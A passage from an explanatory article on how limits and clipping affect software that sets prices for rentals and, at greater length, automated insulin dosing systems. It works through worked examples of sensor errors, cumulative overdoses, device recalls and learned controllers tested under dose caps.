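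If the software's recommended price is always below the company's minimum, a faulty model may never be corrected. Suppose the software wrongly assumes that every extra $10 loses two bookings, and the company has a minimum of $140. At that price, guests book 16 flats a night on average. The software can fit its demand line to this number, giving 44 − 0.2p bookings at price p, but it can't learn the slope from a single price. It therefore recommends $110, the company charges $140, and guests again book 16 flats, as the line predicts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such prices as "uninformative", because different demand curves predict almost the same sales.

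The minimum still protects the company, which earns $2,240 a night instead of the $2,090 it would earn at $110. But the software hasn't improved, so removing the minimum would lose the company as much as before, at least at first. Charging $110 on a few nights would expose the fault, because the line predicts 22 bookings and the company would get only about 19. With average bookings at both prices, the software could calculate the correct slope and recommend $150.

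Airbnb can also compare listings, because hosts choose different minimums. However, owners of nicer homes probably set higher minimums, which makes guests look less sensitive to price than they are. Wu and Schmierer (2026), in *Understanding Guest Preferences and Optimizing Two-sided Marketplaces*, describe how Airbnb deals with this kind of problem by using price differences that arise because rental supply grew faster relative to demand in some places than in others. Compared with experiments, this method slightly overstated how strongly guests respond to prices, so they reduced the estimates accordingly. Airbnb can't rely on experiments alone, partly because hosts set the prices.

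### Small random changes inside the range

Even when prices vary a lot, they can give a misleading estimate of how sensitive guests are to price. If a host raises the minimum price for a festival weekend, high prices coincide with high demand, and guests again look less sensitive than they are.

*Dynamic Learning and Pricing with Model Misspecification* (Nambiar, Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2019) studies a seller with a similar problem. Sales fall linearly as the price rises, but they also depend on covariates such as the season, and that relationship may be nonlinear. The seller's model assumes it is linear. Because the software sets prices using the same covariates, the model's errors become correlated with price, which biases the estimated effect of price.

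They solve this by adding a small random change to every price. The software first clips its recommendation to a range slightly narrower than the manager's, then adds or subtracts a fixed amount at random. It estimates the effect of price from these random changes alone, so neither the covariates nor the manager's reasons for moving the limits bias the result.

With the company's $140 minimum and a random change of $5, a recommendation of $110 first becomes $145 and then either $140 or $150. The price now varies even though the recommendation is below the minimum every night. This costs the company an average of $2.50 a night compared with a steady $145. After a year, an ordinary regression on these prices would estimate the slope with a standard error of about 0.03, small enough to distinguish the true slope of −0.1 from the assumed −0.2.

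The random changes shrink over time. If the permitted range is always at least $60 wide, the change is $30 on the first night, $10 on the 81st and $6 on the 625th. The analysis assumes that the range never becomes narrower than some fixed width, that it always contains the best price, and that the seller roughly knows how strongly demand responds to price.

Under these assumptions, Nambiar and colleagues prove that over T periods, the revenue lost relative to the best straight-line model grows at most in proportion to √T, so the average loss per period approaches zero. No pricing method can guarantee slower growth. The seller can still lose revenue indefinitely relative to the true best price, because the best straight-line model may be poor.

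In simulations with artificial data, the estimates of software that simply charged its latest recommended price became less accurate over time. Adding random changes to the price didn't fix this when the software used ordinary regression. In simulations based on three years of department-store data, the new method earned 8 to 20% more revenue on average than methods that ignored the bias.

### When a narrow range helps

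Limits can also improve what the software learns. Suppose average bookings for the flats follow the curve 30·exp(−p/150), where p is the price in dollars, so that revenue is again highest at $150. If the software fits a straight line to average bookings at eight evenly spaced prices from $50 to $400, it recommends $196. If it fits the line to five prices from $100 to $200, it recommends $151.

The narrower range works better because a short piece of a curve is almost straight, which is also why Besbes and Zeevi's repeated refitting works. This improves the recommendation itself, a separate benefit from the one-off gain of clipping a bad price. But the prices vary less, so the software needs about ten times as many nights to estimate the slope as precisely.

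The range also has to be in the right place. If the company allows only $200 to $300, fitting a line to five prices in that range gives a recommended price of $201. A recommendation so close to the minimum is a reason to try lower prices.

A minimum price can also reduce losses while an algorithm is still learning. *Online Pricing with Reserve Price Constraint for Personal Data Markets* (2019) tested this using Airbnb listings, with market values estimated from the listed prices. The closer the minimum was to the market value, the more it reduced early losses.

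### Recording both prices

A pricing system should record both the price it recommended and the price after clipping. Suppose the company has a minimum of $120 and straight-line demand, as in the earlier table, but records only the recommendations. Its records show 18 bookings at $100, 18 at $120 and 16 at $140, although the guests recorded at $100 actually paid $120. A line fitted to these records shows half the true effect of price, so the system would recommend $233, which would earn 69% of the maximum revenue.

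Recording only the price charged would avoid this mistake but hide others. In the example with the $140 minimum, the price charged is close to the best one and the forecasts of bookings are correct. Only the recommendation of $110 shows that the company and its software disagree. With both numbers, the company can count how often the minimum raises the price and choose nights to test a lower one. *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations* estimates demand from managers' reactions to the software's prices, which requires a record of both. If discounts apply after clipping, the system also needs to record what the guest paid.

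Lizzie explained that if a host charges more than Airbnb's Smart Pricing suggests and gets a booking, the algorithm adjusts. A host's minimum price could therefore raise later recommendations if it is above the suggested price and guests still book.

### When a person approves each price

Some companies have a person review every recommendation. Maxime Cohen and three co-authors analysed this arrangement in the 2026 paper that CRA summarized. They found that software and managers together can do better than either alone, but only if the manager's judgement differs enough from the software's to improve learning and isn't too biased. Early overrides help the software learn, while later ones are most valuable when they correct its mistakes. With the flats, a difference helps because the software could learn the slope from nights at its own price of $110 and nights at the company's $140.

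Miroshnichenko (2026) asks whether new software can learn from records made under an older system in *Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing*. A typical small rental gets only 5 to 8 booked nights a month, so learning from new bookings alone could take two to three years. The study used data from 1,461 nights, 85 of them booked, at one two-room property. In simulations, starting from the old records cut the learning period from about 150 nights to about 30.

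Miroshnichenko argues that the old records need no statistical correction if the same person approved prices under both systems and had the same habits. But if this person accepts 80% of recommendations, and the old software recommended $120 where the new one recommends $150, most of the old records will be at $120 and most of the new ones at $150. Miroshnichenko concedes in the appendix that the two sets of prices need not match. The paper also cites a p-value of 0.000 as evidence of a strong match, but a value that low is evidence of a difference.

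Old records can still be useful without matching, because they show how guests responded to the prices they were charged. But the simulated reduction to 30 nights is weak evidence, since Miroshnichenko acknowledges that the demand model used for testing was fitted to the same records that gave the software its head start. The assumption that hosts' habits stay stable is also doubtful, because a host who comes to trust the software may start approving prices they would once have rejected.

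## Insulin dose limits when the glucose sensor is wrong

A dose of insulin can't be taken back, unlike a bad price, which a host can correct the next day. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they inject it or wear a pump. They usually try to keep their glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Huang, Fu and colleagues note in *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (2026) that severe low glucose can kill within six hours, while the harm from high glucose mostly builds up slowly. High glucose can also become an emergency if the body goes without insulin for long enough.

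*Automated insulin delivery* combines a sensor, a dosing algorithm and a pump. The sensor estimates glucose under the skin, typically every five minutes. The algorithm calculates a dose from the reading, and the pump delivers it either as a slow background flow at the *basal rate* or as a larger single dose called a *bolus*. A wrong reading is an error in live data, and a faulty sensor can repeat the error every five minutes.

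### How OpenAPS limits a dose

OpenAPS is an open-source design that people with diabetes use to build their own systems. It contains no machine learning. Users enter the settings they already use with their pumps, and the algorithm predicts where glucose will end up:

eventual glucose = sensor reading − (sensitivity × active insulin).

*Sensitivity* is how far one unit of insulin lowers glucose. *Active insulin* is insulin the pump has delivered beyond the usual basal amount and that hasn't acted yet. The algorithm has to count it because even fast-acting insulin takes over an hour to reach its peak effect, so glucose can still be high after the pump has delivered enough.

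If eventual glucose is above the target, the original algorithm raises the basal rate for the next 30 minutes. The new rate can't exceed the lowest of three limits: the pump's maximum, three times the day's highest scheduled rate, and four times the rate scheduled for that time. Suppose the pump's maximum is 4 units an hour, and the scheduled rate is 0.6 at night and peaks at 1.0 in the morning. At night the limits are 4, 3 and 2.4, so the pump can deliver at most 2.4 units an hour, which is 1.8 more than scheduled.

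The algorithm also never raises the basal rate if doing so would push active insulin, not counting the user's own boluses, above a maximum that the user sets. This maximum is zero by default. At zero, the system can reduce insulin when glucose is heading too low and later make up for the reduction, but it can't add insulin just because glucose is high.

### One false reading

The numbers below illustrate the arithmetic and are not treatment advice. Suppose a person's true glucose is 120, the target is 110, and one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50. The right correction is (120 − 110)/50, or 0.2 units. But the sensor reads 300, so the algorithm recommends (300 − 110)/50, or 3.8 units. The table shows the resulting glucose after a single dose, both when the reading is false and when it is true.

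| Limit on the dose | Dose | Final glucose if the true value is 120 | Final glucose if the true value is 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 units | Below zero by this formula | 110 |
| 2 units | 2 units | 20 | 200 |
| 1 unit | 1 unit | 70 | 250 |
| 0 units | 0 units | 120 | 300 |

The formula is unrealistic for large overdoses because glucose can't fall below zero, but a value of 20 would already be an emergency. The 1-unit limit leaves the person at the bottom of the normal range. It also slows treatment when the reading of 300 is correct, because the first dose is only about a quarter of what the person needs.

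If the error is brief, a limit on the delivery rate may be enough. At 1.8 extra units an hour, the pump would take more than two hours to deliver 3.8 extra units. If the sensor reads correctly again after ten minutes, the pump has delivered only 0.3 extra units, which lowers glucose by 15.

### Why the sum of the doses needs its own limit

Now suppose the sensor stays at 300, and the algorithm can give a bolus of up to 1 unit every five minutes. It gives 1 unit, subtracts 50 from its prediction to account for that unit, and recommends another 2.8. It gives those 2.8 units over the next three doses, so the person has received all 3.8 units after 15 minutes, and the limit on each dose has only delayed the overdose. If a software fault also stopped the algorithm from counting earlier doses, it would keep giving 12 units an hour.

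The original OpenAPS algorithm can't give boluses because a program that kept sending the same bolus command could deliver a lethal amount of insulin. Pumps limit the size of a bolus but generally not how often it can be repeated. Repeating a command to set the basal rate, however, only makes the same rate last slightly longer.

A compulsory wait between boluses also helps. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which describes a simulated test for learned dosing systems, combines a maximum bolus for each patient with a 60-minute wait. If the maximum were 1 unit, a stuck sensor could cause four 1-unit doses over three hours instead of over 15 minutes.

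AAPS, an Android app for automated insulin dosing, limits both the size of each dose and the total active insulin. Each small automatic bolus is the smallest of three amounts: the basal insulin for a set time, such as 30 minutes; half the insulin currently required; and the amount left before active insulin reaches its limit. If the basal rate is 1 unit an hour and the active-insulin limit is 1 unit, the app responds to the false reading of 300 with two boluses of 0.5 units and then stops. Without the active-insulin limit, it would deliver 3 units within 25 minutes.

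A limit on active insulin doesn't cap the total delivered overnight, because the algorithm can replace insulin as it wears off. Suppose the limit is 1 unit, the pump delivers that unit at once, and each dose wears off evenly over four hours. If the sensor keeps reading 300, the pump delivers about 2.7 units in those four hours, of which 1.7 have already acted. True glucose falls from 120 to 70 after about two and three-quarter hours, and to about 34 after four. Somebody still has to notice the error, but the limit slows the fall and leaves less insulin still to act when they do.

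Small adjustments add up in the same way when software learns a user's settings. iAPS, a related app, can adapt its settings from the user's data, usually every night. It can change the sensitivity setting by at most 10% each time. Seven 10% reductions in a row would take it from 50 to about 24, and the algorithm would then recommend about 8 units instead of 3.8 for a reading of 300. The app therefore also limits the overall change. If that limit were 30%, sensitivity couldn't fall below 35 and the recommendation for the same reading couldn't exceed 5.4 units.

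### Choosing a limit from the harm it allows

Setting the insulin cap at the largest dose that could be right, as the baker did with orders, would fail because 3.8 units is the right dose when glucose really is 300. A cap that allowed every correct dose would also allow the whole overdose. A useful cap has to exclude some correct doses, so clipping is no longer guaranteed to be harmless.

The person can instead start from the lowest glucose they are willing to risk. Let F be that level, G the true glucose when the sensor fails, s the sensitivity, and R the amount by which the person could raise their glucose by eating. If the error is brief, the most active insulin they can safely allow is

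(G − F + R)/s.

With G = 120, F = 70, s = 50 and no food, the limit is 1 unit. A snack that raises glucose by 60 increases the limit to 2.2 units. If the sensor might fail when true glucose is 90, the limit without food falls to 0.4 units. This calculation doesn't require knowing how often the sensor fails, whereas Chen and colleagues' theorem on wrong covariates balances gains and losses across many decisions.

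OpenAPS uses the same reasoning for its rate limit. Even in the worst malfunction, the pump should never deliver insulin faster than the user can easily counteract by eating fast-acting carbohydrates. In the night-time example, offsetting the extra 1.8 units an hour would take enough food to raise glucose by 90 mg/dL for every hour of the fault. An adult who is awake could eat that much, but someone asleep couldn't, and an alarm that relies on the same sensor wouldn't wake them because the sensor still reads 300. A cautious user would therefore set R to zero at night.

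A later version of OpenAPS gives small boluses and relies on withholding later insulin to counteract them. Before each bolus, it sets the basal rate to zero for long enough to bring glucose back to a safe range even if the user's meal stops being absorbed. At a basal rate of 1 unit an hour, an hour at zero offsets 1 unit. The pump already has this instruction, so the safeguard still works if the connection fails. It works less well if the connection is fine but the sensor keeps reading 300, because the algorithm then keeps adding insulin.

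Mealtimes make it harder to choose a limit on active insulin. When AAPS gives automatic boluses, its limit also counts the boluses that users take for meals, so the limit has to be high enough to allow them. The app's documentation suggests starting with the average meal bolus plus three times the highest basal rate. For someone who takes 5 units with a meal and has a peak basal rate of 1 unit an hour, that is 8 units. Between meals, all 8 units are available for a false correction, so the limit wouldn't stop the overdose of 3.8 units. AAPS also has fixed ceilings that users can't exceed, such as 3 units for a child, 7 for a teenager and 12 for an adult. These prevent extreme settings, but 12 units would still lower this person's glucose by 600 mg/dL according to the formula.

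### Readings that are too low

A cap on insulin can't help when the sensor reads too low. Suppose true glucose is 250 and the sensor reads 60. The person needs 2.8 extra units, but the algorithm stops delivery, and a dose of zero is below any cap. If the usual basal rate is 1 unit an hour, three hours without it leaves glucose about 150 higher than it would have been. OpenAPS stops insulin for 30 minutes at a time and renews the stop as long as the reading is low and not rising. The pump therefore resumes delivery by itself if the connection fails, but a sensor that keeps sending low readings can keep insulin off for hours.

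A minimum dose would prevent this, but it would also give insulin to someone whose glucose really was low. Low glucose can kill much faster than high glucose, so stopping delivery is the safer choice when there is only one reading. The person needs a second source of information, such as a finger-prick test, or an alarm that sounds whenever delivery has been off for a long time.

On 24 November 2025, Abbott announced that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors could read too low because of a fault on one production line (Abbott, 2025). About 3 million sensors in the United States came from that line, and Abbott estimated that about half were already used or expired. Worldwide, the company had received reports of 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths potentially associated with the fault. None of the deaths was in the United States.

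The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put the recall in its most serious class in February 2026. According to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths by 7 January. The notice describes wrong decisions people made after falsely low readings, such as eating too much or skipping or delaying insulin. The sensors can also send readings to connected devices, but the notice has no separate figure for automated pumps, so it doesn't show how much automated dosing contributed to the harm.

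The opposite fault had led to a smaller recall in July 2024. The FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) Sensor Recall* covers three lots of Libre 3 sensors, a small number of which could read too high, and lists two injuries and no deaths. The later recall, for falsely low readings, involved far more sensors, so the difference in reported harm doesn't mean that falsely high readings are safer.

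Insulin delivery can also stop when the glucose sensor is right. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports the recall of certain Tandem Mobi pumps that can falsely detect a blockage. The pump then suspends delivery until the user acknowledges the alarm and restarts delivery. By 28 October 2026, the manufacturer had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths. The fault is in a safety feature that doesn't account for the harm of stopping insulin.

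### Learned controllers in simulations

OpenAPS applies a fixed formula, but researchers are testing controllers that learn from data. *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network on simulated patients and intensive-care records to predict glucose. A search procedure uses the predictions to propose a dose every five minutes. The system then clips the dose to between 0 and 3 units, and to within 0.75 units of the previous dose.

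In tests on ten simulated patients, glucose was between 70 and 180 for 77.6% of the time. The next table shows the time patients spent below 70, on average and for the worst-affected fifth.

| Condition | Average time below 70 | Worst-affected fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 3.8% | 11.0% |
| Random sensor errors (standard deviation 10 mg/dL) | 6.8% | 30.5% |
| 5% of readings missing at random | 9.2% | 37.4% |

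The simulated patients had long periods of low glucose even though the dose limits were in force throughout. One reason is probably that the limits were very wide. The patients used about 46 units of insulin a day, and the limits would allow that much in less than an hour and a half, with no cap on the total.

In the run that Zhang and colleagues analysed, the system clipped every proposed dose, by an average of 1.7 units. But 46 units a day is only 0.16 units per five-minute cycle, so if the run was typical, most doses were far below the 3-unit cap that guards against overdoses. The minimum of zero or the limit on changes must then have caused most of the clipping. The search also evaluated each proposal only after clipping it, so going outside the limits did little to lower a proposal's score. A high rate of clipping is therefore weak evidence that a limit is useful.

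Limits adapted to each patient's insulin sensitivity worked slightly better than uniform ones. Average time below 70 fell from 3.8% to 3.2%, and the share of doses clipped fell to 72%. Adapting the limits helps because the same dose lowers glucose more in some patients than in others. In the earlier example, the 1-unit limit left the person at 70, but it would have left them at 20 if one unit lowered glucose by 100 instead of 50.

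Zhang and colleagues also applied the uniform limits to other learned controllers, but the limits didn't make two of them, SAC and TD3, safe. These two choose doses directly instead of searching through predictions. In the main results, patients' glucose was below 70 for 26% of the time with SAC and 35% with TD3. In the paired comparisons in the same paper, the figures were about 14% and 24%.

Huang and colleagues' system instead rejects any dosing plan predicted to take glucose below 54 mg/dL. Its controller learns by trial and error on simulated patients, and a second learned model predicts the effect of each possible dose. Simulated adults spent 72.51% of the time in the normal range, an increase of 2.54% over the comparison model, without more severe highs or lows.

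This safeguard can catch a bad dose when the readings are right, but it depends on the same sensor as the controller. With a false reading of 300 and a sensitivity of 50, predicted glucose by simple arithmetic stays above 54 for any dose up to 4.9 units, so a check of this kind would accept the 3.8-unit overdose. The fixed limit wouldn't stop it either, because the pump's maximum is usually 5 units a minute.

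### Trials in people

Some learned controllers have reached human trials, mostly as copies of conventional ones. In *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025), six adults used a small neural network for a week. The review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reports that 99% of the network's small boluses were within 0.032 units of what the original algorithm would have given. Glucose was in range 67.7% of the time when users didn't announce their meals, and below 70 mg/dL 1.6% of the time. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* describes another small trial, in which a neural network kept glucose in range 86.1% of the time and a conventional controller 87.5%. A network that copies a controller this closely will probably also copy its response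 to a false reading, so it needs the same limits.

According to Clinical Trials Finder's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming*, a study was recruiting 16 participants in 2026 to test a component that adds mealtime insulin to an existing algorithm's doses. The component was trained by trial and error.

*A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults* (Kobayati, El Fathi and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these trials, tested a limit on cumulative changes. It randomly assigned 84 people who inject insulin to use either an app with fixed settings or one that learned from their data and adjusted their doses every week. After 12 weeks, HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over recent months, had fallen by 0.40 percentage points more with the learning app (95% interval 0.05 to 0.75). Neither group had any severe low glucose, and time below range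 didn't differ between them.

If the learning app's changes added up to more than 30%, a clinician had to approve them before the participant saw them. This happened 50 times, and the clinicians approved every change without modification. The algorithm may have been right each time, so the trial doesn't show whether the check would have stopped a bad change. The 30% is also measured from the last approved dose, so two approved increases of 30% would raise a dose by 69%.
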